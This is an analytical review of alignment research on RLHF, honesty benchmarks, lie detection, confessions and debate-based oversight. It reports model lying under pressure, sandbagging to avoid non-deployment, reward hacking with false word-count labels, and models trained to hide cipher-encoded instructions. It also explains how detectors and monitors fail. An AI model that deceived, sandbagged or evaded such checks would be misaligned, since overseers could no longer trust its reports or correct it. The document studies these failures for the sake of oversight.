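| Injury filter | Definition of an injury | Adversarial training tools, lessons about measuring reliability | Redwood moved to simpler settings |

Hubinger's prediction fits the two summarization projects poorly, since most of the effort there seems to have gone into methods that would work on other tasks. It fits WebGPT somewhat better. But he had already exempted the Reddit project, which he regarded as open-ended research, and none of the four teams was trying to finish a product. People who cared about alignment designed all four projects and chose tasks that would teach them something. The results therefore show that a careful team can limit domain engineering, but they are much weaker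 evidence about what would happen by default if many teams without that background heard a call to make language models useful.

The injury filter suggests that research shouldn't be judged only by how much of it concerns alignment. Nearly everything Redwood did served a question about alignment, so the project's share in the illustrative model would be close to 1. Yet the project on Reddit summaries had the most influence, and it looked more like ordinary machine learning. Four projects are too few to establish a rule, and summarization had the advantage of being a problem that the available methods could solve.

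Christiano, who led the summarization team, later proposed a stricter test. He did not consider every improvement to RLHF an improvement in alignment, and wanted researchers to explain which important failure their work addressed. His examples included failures too rare to show up in training, answers that overseers cannot judge, and models that do not report information they have. The book project easily passes this test, but a better way to filter Reddit posts does not.

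### From summaries to instructions

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the summarization method to whatever customers asked GPT-3 to do. They called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to a range of requests, then ranked the models' outputs from best to worst. These rankings replaced the comparisons between summaries.

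The tuned models did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, a loss the researchers called an alignment tax. They reduced it by adding some of the original next-token training to the tuning.

Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time. InstructGPT's training method, which had been developed on Reddit posts, could get a model to attempt almost any written request.

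Ouyang and colleagues also compared InstructGPT with models trained on practical tasks. OpenAI fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on two collections of standard language tasks rewritten as instructions, FLAN from Google and T0 from the BigScience research collaboration. The tasks include translation, sentiment classification and questions with known answers. Annotators preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time.

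It is hard to tell how much this result supports Hubinger, because the comparison changed several things at once. InstructGPT was trained for a general property, following the user's instructions, and it beat models trained on many specific tasks. But it also learned from requests like those in the test, and from annotators who applied similar standards. The FLAN and T0 versions learned from tasks with answers that a computer could mark, such as classification and question answering. Those two uses made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

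The FLAN and T0 versions also did worse than a GPT-3 trained only to imitate the contractors' written answers. That training used no reward model, so part of InstructGPT's advantage came from more suitable examples.

The comparison shows that training on a wide range of real requests, with people judging the answers, suits real users better than training on standard tests. It does not test Cotra's strategy against Hubinger's, because she wanted fuzzy tasks that a computer can't mark and would not have recommended the FLAN or T0 tasks as alignment research. The history is more relevant to their dispute, since OpenAI reached a fairly general form of alignment through one practical task and carried over little of what it had done specifically for that task.

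InstructGPT could attempt many kinds of task, but its training inherited the weaknesses of human judgement. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* gives the example of sycophancy, in which a model insincerely agrees with its user. A team working on truthfulness therefore could not solve its problem just by adopting InstructGPT's training method.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Hubinger gave less weight to know-how and better assistants because he expected both to arrive by default. Cotra answered that a lasting solution was also pretty likely to arrive by default, so the question in each case was how much sooner a deliberate effort would bring it. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, funded much of the field. Cotra guessed that without their push, the work would come a couple of years later and there would be less of it. She gave Christiano's introduction of human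 feedback at OpenAI as an example.

Christiano told that history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). When he started at OpenAI in 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. He considered simulating the judgements, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people. A first attempt with language models that year did not look promising. His colleague Geoffrey Irving later built a larger team, which completed its first language model project in 2019 after a lot of work on infrastructure. In the Reddit project, the team refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Some of the team then applied it to products, while others began the work on books.

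He thought the early start had been worthwhile because researchers learn more about hard problems once basic solutions exist. Until someone has tried RLHF, it is hard to interest people in a failure it would not fix. More ambitious proposals, such as debate, also need a way to learn from expensive judgements. He added that a field that avoids all useful work may have trouble putting its ideas into practice when it matters.

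Some people think this work did more harm than good. A commenter on the post argued that RLHF made ChatGPT possible, and that ChatGPT's success started a race between Google and Microsoft that added about $10 billion in investment. The commenter also pointed out that no other company focused on AI capabilities, except Anthropic, had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT. Anthropic had started work on a general assistant in 2021, but many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

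Christiano replied that RLHF had not mattered much to companies' income. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use, was designed for conversation and revealed progress that the public had missed, and that training on good example dialogues would have had a similar effect. He cited two versions of GPT-3.5, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning only for text-davinci-003, but he thought the two differed only modestly.

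This comparison supports his argument less than it seems to. According to another commenter, OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on the outputs that human reviewers rated highest. Both versions had therefore learned from people's judgements, so the difference between them shows only what reinforcement learning added, not how well OpenAI would have done without any work on human feedback.

The first commenter later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved so erratically that the commenter considered it unsellable. If Microsoft had used ordinary fine-tuning on conversations, as outsiders guessed, then RLHF might have made Sydney a viable product instead of an embarrassment. Someone else replied that Microsoft seemed to have trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways text-davinci-002 did not. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it.

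Christiano and the commenter came closer to agreeing on the size of the harm than their first comments suggest. The commenter estimated total investment in AI at perhaps $200 to $500 billion a year, so another $10 billion would increase it by 2 to 5%. Christiano accepted that figure as plausible. He thought releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while the commenter put it at 8 to 16. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought it forward by a few days.

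Another objection is that the alignment researchers who developed RLHF either achieved nothing, because companies would have developed it anyway, or are responsible for the harm, because companies would not have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if it is inevitable, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. His answer fits Cotra's emphasis on speed, but it also means that her programme can be credited only with what people did with the extra time.

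Christiano had expected debate and the division of tasks into parts to start giving interesting results with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but his estimate of the model size needed was too low by a factor of about 100. He considered this the most convincing argument against the impact of his work, since much of the research that was supposed to follow RLHF did not go well until models improved, and researchers could have spent the interval on methods that suited smaller models. If RLHF came two years early but the research that followed it had to wait 18 months for better models, that research moved forward by only six months.

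These figures are invented, and RLHF also had uses that did not depend on debate. But the episode suggests that Cotra's "couple of years" is an upper limit on what her programme gained, at least for this method. It somewhat supports Hubinger's decision to discount know-how, but not his claim that task work yields little insight, since companies would have had to do much the same work to learn the same lessons later.

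### What companies do for their own reasons

Christiano expected RLHF to become more important to companies over time, and companies to become more certain to develop it without help from alignment researchers. By 2026 the first prediction had clearly come true. Companies sell agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer. A customer who asks an agent to repair one program does not want it to change others, so the company has a strong reason to make the agent follow instructions, whatever the company thinks about long-term risks.

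This pressure could even stop a release. If a company found in testing that a new agent often went beyond what its user had authorized, it might hold the agent back to protect its business or to prevent wider harm, and outsiders could not easily tell which. Either way, the company would be testing a product for the kind of general property Hubinger wanted people to study.

Companies have less reason to correct faults that customers like or cannot see. Users may enjoy flattery, and patients may prefer a comforting answer to a correct one. If neither the customer nor the company's annotators can tell that an answer is wrong, nobody complains. Sandwiching addresses such cases, but it requires researchers to deny expert help to the people training the model, and a company that could hire doctors has little commercial reason to do that. Hilton doubted that anyone outside the alignment community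 would soon work on negligent falsehoods, a problem in his own field, and thought that a team interested only in capabilities would have built WebGPT with much less human feedback.

Commercial work also does little to address the hidden goals that worry Hubinger. A test of whether a model keeps to its authorized scope catches only models that stray during the test, so a model that behaves well because it recognizes the test would pass. The company would then have no commercial reason to withhold it.

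## What direct work on honesty has produced

In 2021 Cotra predicted that a call to make GPT-3 honest would mostly lead people to correct errors that annotators could already spot, and Hubinger granted that it might. Researchers have since done a good deal of work with honesty as its stated goal. For each project, we can ask whether it dealt with questions that people could not check for themselves, and whether it needed a concrete task to supply the right answers. A truthfulness team that needs trivia questions or programming problems still relies partly on tasks.

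### A general assistant

Nine months after the exchange, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) defended the direct approach in terms close to Hubinger's. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, they wrote that anyone who can try to address a problem directly "needs a good excuse for not doing so". They argued that alignment researchers had such an excuse until large language models gave them a capable, general-purpose AI to study. The team therefore set out to build a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They wanted it to be general so that people could ask it anything, which would expose many kinds of failure and make it easier to compare techniques.

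"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" starts with the simplest technique, a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. The paper tests whether models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, given this prompt, favour the better of two answers to about 200 questions. The prompt helped, especially with large models. It also improved large models' results on questions about harm, although none of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. On programming problems, the prompt worsened the small models' results but improved those of the two largest.

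The honesty scores are harder to interpret. The models did better on honesty than on any other category, which the researchers found ironic because the same models made things up in conversation. They admitted that their questions tested a mixture of accuracy, modesty and other qualities, and did not account for what a model knew. A larger model could therefore score higher on honesty just by knowing more. They found that adding examples from TruthfulQA to the prompt raised a model's score on that test much more than their own prompt did, and concluded that the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA are not a difficult alignment problem in themselves. This is the kind of easy success that Cotra expected.

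The project also ran into the difficulty she wanted people to study. Mechanical Turk workers made about 6,000 comparisons between the models' answers. Their ratings rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters, but hardly distinguished that model from the one with 52 billion. Askell and colleagues did not believe the two were equally capable, and blamed the workers' brief instructions and incentive to finish quickly.

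The other main result concerned preference models, Anthropic's name for reward models, which are trained to score answers. When answers range from worse to better, as summaries do, preference models chose better answers than models trained to imitate good examples, and their lead tended to grow with model size. When an answer is simply right or wrong, as when code passes or fails its tests, they had little advantage. They also needed fewer human comparisons if they had first trained on public data from Reddit, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. These are general lessons about learning what people want, but the team learned them partly from OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries, so the direct project depended on data from a practical one.

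### Looking for knowledge inside a model

Supervision by annotators fails when they cannot tell whether an answer is true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) tried to do without annotators by looking for signs of truth in a model's internal activity, which is close to what Yudkowsky had recommended.

Their method starts with a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and turns it into two statements, one that answers "Yes" (x⁺) and one that answers "No" (x⁻). The researchers run both through the model and record its internal activity. The two recordings differ partly because one statement ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove that difference, the researchers subtract the average recording for all "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for the "No" statements. A probe, which is a small program that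 reads a model's internal activity, then converts each adjusted recording φ into a probability that the statement is true:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

Here θ is a list of weights, b is a single number, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. Nobody tells the probe which statements are true. Training adjusts θ and b to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

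[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The first term is a penalty for inconsistency. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by answering 0.5 every time, and the second term discourages that by requiring one of the two probabilities to be close to 0. Some invented outputs show how the terms work together:

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
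|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

To get an answer, the researchers average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). The first row gives an 85% chance that cats are mammals and the last gives 15%, yet both have the same loss. The method can therefore sort the statements into two groups but cannot tell which group is true. Burns and colleagues described a possible solution, but in their tests they used whichever labeling scored higher against the known answers.

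The researchers tested the method on six models and ten collections of questions. They left one model out of the averages because its developers had already trained it on most of the collections. For the other five, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% when the researchers asked the models in the ordinary way. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. In another test, the researchers put several questions with wrong answers before the real question. This did not mislead most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. For that model at least, the probe could find an answer that the model's output no longer gave.

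About a year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss does not single out truth, because any way of dividing the questions into two groups can achieve the lowest possible loss. Suppose a probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 whenever a question has an even number of letters, and does the reverse for all other questions. Both terms of the loss are always zero, even though the probe's outputs don't depend on which answers are correct.

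The proof does not show that training would ever produce such a probe, so the team ran experiments. They asked about the sentiment of film reviews and randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of them identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced an expert called Alice and gave her opinion of each review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the original method removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements and treats the next most prominent as knowledge.

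A probe that detects Alice's opinion is a bigger problem than one that detects the word "banana", because a language model has to represent what many different people believe in order to predict what they write. A probe trained on patients' questions might detect what a typical forum user thinks about antibiotics. It would look accurate wherever forum users are right, and researchers could discover the mistake only on questions they could answer themselves. Farquhar and colleagues expected later unsupervised methods to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

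### Separating honesty from accuracy

Anthropic's earlier honesty questions did not separate what a model knows from whether it says what it knows. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates them by comparing the truth, the model's belief, and its statement under pressure. A model is inaccurate if its belief is false, and it lies if it states something other than its belief in order to convince someone.

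To find out what a model believes, the researchers asked it about a fact three times without pressure, and added two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the answers were inconsistent, they recorded no belief. They then gave the model a reason to say something false. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure they used, which include asking the model to invent statistics, asking it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and testing whether it will defend an earlier false claim.

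The test has about 1,500 examples and was run on 30 models. Among ten well-known ones, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. No model was openly honest more than 46% of the time, because many answers were evasive. Those models are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones, but the trend across models is still informative. In a comparison of 27 models, the ones trained with more computing power were much more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and somewhat less honest (−0.60). If the medical team waited for a larger model, it could expect its adviser to know more medicine but not to be more candid about it. Honesty did not improve with scale by default, which is a point in favour of working on it directly.

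MASK covers only facts that people had already verified. It also treats a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief, so a model that told the same lie every time would count as sincerely mistaken. It is therefore a good test of whether pressure changes what a model says, but it is poorly suited to detecting consistent deception.

### Planting a secret

Researchers can study knowledge that overseers lack by training a model to keep a secret that the researchers know. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a word without saying it. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. That secret was fairly easy to guess from the hints. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) adds less obvious secrets. In one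 example, a model assumes its user is a woman, or a man, but denies knowing the user's gender. The assumption affects its advice, but each answer looks harmless on its own.

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, including Hubinger, then compared a wide range of remedies in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (2025). They used five settings in which a version of Claude was dishonest. In one, each request included an extra instruction written in a simple cipher that moved every letter 19 places along the alphabet. The researchers trained the model to obey the hidden instruction and to deny knowing about it. An overseer without the cipher could not tell that the denial was false, but the model could clearly decode such instructions, because it followed new ones it had not seen in training.

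Wang and colleagues barred every technique from using knowledge of the settings. They could train a lie detector on unrelated true and false statements, for example, but not on labelled lies about ciphers. Their reason, which Cotra would also have given, was that honesty matters most where people cannot check the answers. The researchers knew the secrets but used them only for scoring, the same limit Wentworth had stressed for the experts in sandwiching.

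The models gave honest answers 27% of the time on average. Fine-tuning them to respond honestly when a user encourages deception, on subjects unrelated to the tests, raised this to 52%. Also prompting them to be honest raised it to 65%. Lie detection was harder to improve. The researchers measured it by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so guessing scores 0.5. Asking the model whether its own statement was true already scored 0.82, and the best technique reached only 0.88. More complicated methods, including probes and steering, did worse than prompting and fine-tuning, so these tests did not yet support Yudkowsky's hope of finding a model's knowledge by looking inside it.

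### Are the trained liars lying?

In one of the five settings, Wang and colleagues trained a model to do mathematics as badly as a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. It is hard to tell whether, without the password, the model knows the right answer and hides it or has just become worse at mathematics. When they had the model continue the conversation after a wrong solution, it admitted the mistake 77% of the time, but it also "admitted" mistakes in 40% of its correct solutions.

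In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive. They found little evidence that most of these models believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may have learned to say it by reflex. In either case the model is not lying, so a lie detector that doesn't flag the statement has not made a mistake.

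They trained 13 new models that mention the secret in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. They also checked whether this secret belief affected other behaviour. One model, trained to believe that its user was a woman, translated "I went to the bakery" into French with feminine endings, then claimed to know nothing about the user's gender. On unfamiliar questions where gender mattered, the models acted on their secret belief in 60% or 78% of cases, depending on which version of Qwen they were built from.

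The team then compared lies that they had asked for in a prompt with lies that came from training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing scores 0.5:

| What the detector uses | Lies requested in a prompt | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity during the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Internal activity when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
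| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, a separate model that reads the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained liars. That score overstates how well it works, because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the secret. This was hard to avoid, since researchers can test a detector only on lies they can confirm in another way. Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors might be useful alongside other tools, but could not justify a claim such as 95% confidence that a model lacks a particular goal. Another team had reported that its probe caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. When Cooney and colleagues fixed a discrepancy in how the code set the threshold, the share of lies caught fell to 73%.

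Detectors trained on examples of lying can also fail on kinds of lie they weren't trained on. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples from 12 situations and fine-tuned models to recognize their own lies. On kinds of lie that appeared in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking a model that had no such training. The detectors seemed to pick up surface features. One that had learned to spot a false claim of inability also caught deliberately bad chess moves, but detectors trained on false factual claims did not generalize to role-play.

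The examples were often doubtful, and about a quarter of the labels changed when the team had GPT-5 review them. In one example from MASK, the model speaks for a drug company that has recalled a painkiller over possible contamination. Its manager would rather talk about a packaging defect, and the model blames the packaging. The model may be lying or playing a character who would say that.

Much larger models did far better without special training. Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 on these lies when the researchers just asked it. Across model sizes, models did better when asked whether another AI had lied than when asked about themselves. This suggests that they were looking for clues in the transcript that a well-informed person might also notice, rather than reporting private knowledge. If so, the skill may be of little use for lies that leave no such clues.

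Some researchers have looked for models that conceal things for other reasons. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests lie detection on censored models, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, which nobody had trained for an honesty experiment. One small model gave so few truthful answers that the researchers had to generate 300 more and use a looser definition of truthfulness. In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build the best lie detector, according to the research group EleutherAI. A model trained against even a good detector may learn to evade it. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) reports that such training reduces deception under certain conditions, including that the detector catches a large share of lies.

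### Confessions

Another approach is to get models to report their own misconduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that asks a model, after it answers, to list the instructions it should have followed, say whether it followed each one, and mention anything it was unsure about. A reward model scores this confession only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a programming test can therefore keep its reward for passing and earn another for admitting that it cheated.

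OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, there was a 4.4% chance that the model would break its instructions and fail to confess. That figure depends partly on how often the model broke its instructions. It would be the same if the model did so in 44% of cases and failed to confess in a tenth of them, or did so in 8.8% of cases and failed to confess in half of them.

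One experiment used a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its actual length, and the judge often accepted the wrong labels. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more honest during training, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

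Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explained this with a calculation in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a trick. Training will favour the trick. Suppose that denying the trick also has a 50% chance of fooling the judge. An honest confession can point to the false word count, which even a weak judge can check. If the judge accepts such confessions more than half the time, confessing earns more reward than denying.

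It is less clear how much of the improvement in confessions comes from honesty. After training, the model was less likely to express uncertainty about whether it had misbehaved and more likely to count the misbehaviour as a failure. The OpenAI researchers found no deliberate omissions in the trained model's faulty confessions, but they later checked the untrained model and found none there either. Training may have made the confessions more thorough without correcting any dishonesty.

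One of the tests also gave worse results after training. In that test, the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to get answers wrong on purpose. In most of the failures, the trained model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it was trying to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues considered these borderline cases. Hubinger wants models to report their real intentions, so for him the motive is the important part. The OpenAI researchers also noted that a model may confess honestly to what it is asked about and never mention a problem that nobody asked about.

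*Spilling the Beans* (Li, 2025) found that training models to admit simple mistakes can make them more honest about serious matters. Li trained models to make occasional factual errors and admit them when asked, then gave them a hidden objective alongside a user's task and questioned them about it. The trained models revealed their hidden objectives almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98, while the original models lied and scored 0. F1 combines the share of real cases detected with the share of detections that are correct. Reportedly, the training had almost no effect without the deliberate errors, because the models were already honest about their mistakes in that setting. Researchers training for honesty may therefore need situations where the model would otherwise lie, and practical tasks are one source of them.

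OpenAI's researchers can add confessions to all the tasks they use in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the judge does not need to know the correct answers. A model learning to give better medical advice, for example, could also learn to report that it had guessed a dose. The goal would be direct in Hubinger's sense, but the training would use the practical tasks that Cotra wanted researchers to work on.

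### Who could have checked the answers?

| Work | Could people check the answers? | What supplied the right answers |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant | Mostly | Questions written by the team, existing summaries and code tests |
| Truth probes | Yes | Film reviews, topic labels and general-knowledge questions |
| MASK | Yes | Facts that people had verified |
| Planted secrets and trained liars | The researchers could, but an ordinary overseer often could not | Secrets that the researchers had chosen |
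| Confessions | In the tests, yes; training did not require it | Tasks with rules that a model might break |

Cotra was largely right about the questions that researchers would use, since hardly any of this work tested a model on something that no person knew. But she had also expected dull work on particular errors, and apart from some of the early prompting, little of it was like that. Burns and colleagues intended their method for questions that nobody can answer, but they tested it on film reviews because they needed known answers to score it. By late 2025, Hubinger and his colleagues had made it a rule that the methods could not rely on known answers. As with the four practical projects, most of these researchers already cared about alignment, so we can learn little from their choices about what a wider group would have done by default.

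Every project also needed an outside source of right answers, which fits Hubinger's remark that alignment cannot be wholly separated from a task. But the tasks took little work to set up. Training a model on a cipher did not require collecting drug guidelines, for example, and Wang and colleagues could compare many techniques in five settings within a single project. This supports Hubinger's argument that direct work allows faster experiments.

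The lessons are more mixed in value. Many are warnings that a method may fail: a probe may find Alice's opinion instead of the truth, or a lie detector may recognize only the lies it was trained on. These warnings can keep other teams from trusting a bad method, but they don't make a model more honest. General honesty training is the best candidate for a positive insight because it worked in settings that its training data didn't cover. It still left about half of the answers dishonest, or about a third with a prompt added.

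Cotra's programme can also check a model only where someone already knows the answer. Sandwiching needs doctors to judge the model's medical answers, just as a planted-secret experiment needs someone who knows the secret. Doctors are more expensive, but they can test a model on knowledge it picked up in ordinary training. A planted secret is artificial, so results from it may not carry over to that kind of knowledge.

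## Whether methods developed on one task work on others

The truthfulness team and the medical team both want methods that work beyond the cases they were tested on. If a method that helps lay annotators judge medical advice fails on legal advice, we have little reason to trust it on questions that no expert can answer. The illustrative model used invented chances of transfer, but there is some real evidence, because researchers have tried several oversight methods on more than one task since 2022.

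### People with an unreliable assistant

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experiment based on sandwiching. Participants answered hard multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that often got such questions wrong. Some of the questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions for students and professionals, many of which need specialized knowledge that the participants lacked. The others came from QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories of about 5,000 words each. A story of that length normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but the participants had only five minutes.

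| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked plainly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, people using the model did better than people alone or the model alone. Going by the table, the model's help closed about 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU, and about 63% on QuALITY. The MMLU figure is rougher because its expert score is a guess at what a committee of specialists would achieve.

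The participants only talked to the model, and this worked for two quite different handicaps. But the most useful ways of talking to it depended on the task. On MMLU, participants learned to trust the model's facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They often asked about each possible answer in a new conversation. On QuALITY they had little time for that, so they asked for quotations and looked them up in the story. A medical team could borrow the general idea of questioning a model, but would have to find out for itself which questions expose bad medical advice.

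The experiment was small, with 100 questions for each condition and five participants for each task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who scored higher alone than the model did (84% and 89%). The design requires people who know less than the model, but these exclusions also make it harder to see when the model's help is useless. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which nobody could tell them in real oversight. This probably didn't teach them much, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

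The participants' overconfidence is more worrying. When their combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Some participants had accepted false claims that the model made confidently. Without known answers to check against, researchers would have had only the 99% figure to judge how far to trust these votes.

### Debate when the judge lacks a text

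In debate, a method Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. The judge may be unable to find a flaw in an argument, but the opposing system has a reason to point it out. The method depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on QuALITY questions with two possible answers. The debaters could read the story each question was about, but the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. The accuracy of language-model judges rose from 48%, which is no better than guessing, to 76%.

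Khan and colleagues also tried "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single model that has to argue for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Human judges were right 78% of the time under consultancy, and model judges 54%.

They then made the models more persuasive, for example by having a model write several arguments and keeping the one that seemed most convincing. More persuasive models made judges more accurate in debate, where each model had an opponent, but less accurate in consultancy, where a single model argued alone. Wentworth would have predicted the result for consultancy, since selecting for arguments that look good to people misled the judges.

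Khan and colleagues' debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text, which is an unusual advantage. The researchers acknowledged that without this check, a debater could have made up a different story in which its answer was correct. The text was also the only thing the judges lacked. But a lay annotator who reads two opposing accounts of a drug trial may have every relevant page and still not know what a confidence interval is.

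### Debate when the judge lacks skill

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate also helps a judge who lacks skill. They ran debates on nine sets of questions, with language models as the judges. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In five others, on subjects including mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually a weaker model. The ninth set included images.

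When the article was hidden, debate helped every judge except the weakest, though letting the judge read the article helped more. Most of the benefit disappeared on the five sets where judges lacked skill. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse after a debate than on its own. So did Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the debaters were also Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it was not overseeing a stronger model.

The two judges in between are the best guide to how debate might work for a person overseeing a stronger model. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after a debate (p = 0.037). If debate made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference (p = 0.1). Because GPT-3.5's modest improvement was the one success among several comparisons, it is weak evidence that debate helps.

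A likely explanation is that a quotation can show a judge who has not read a story what a character did, while a judge who cannot follow a proof has no similarly simple way to check whether a step is valid. If so, debate would help the medical team when a disagreement is about what a guideline says, and much less when it is about clinical judgement. The result from QuALITY did carry over to other tasks where the text was hidden from the judge, so whether a method transfers seems to depend less on whether the tasks share a subject than on whether the judge lacks the same thing in both.

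Kenton and colleagues found another possible use for debate. In some comparisons, the model argued for the answer it would have given anyway, as an ordinary assistant does. A judge who heard only from that model was about as likely to believe it when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made judges much better at noticing wrong answers and a little worse at accepting right ones. Training a model on a judge's verdicts can reinforce the model's mistakes, so developers may want an opponent even where debate doesn't raise the judge's overall accuracy.

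Both teams prompted existing models rather than training them to debate. Kenton and colleagues suspected that ordinary training prepares a judge better for answering questions than for assessing debates. Training for debate might therefore improve the results on tasks that need skill. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) moves towards this by using weak judges' labels as training rewards. The judges see a critic's argument when they label each answer.

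### From model judges to human judges

Researchers often use weak language models in place of human judges because they are cheaper and faster. Khan and colleagues' human study took over a thousand hours of annotators' time, whereas Kenton and colleagues could run about five million model calls. The number of experiments researchers can run was one of Hubinger's concerns, and model judges greatly increase it, but the results then have to transfer from models to people.

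Methods developed on one task may not work on others. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debates (p = 0.028), while weaker AI judges did not improve. A method that fails with model judges might therefore still work with people. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the reported p-value for this increase is 1.0, so it is not evidence of transfer.

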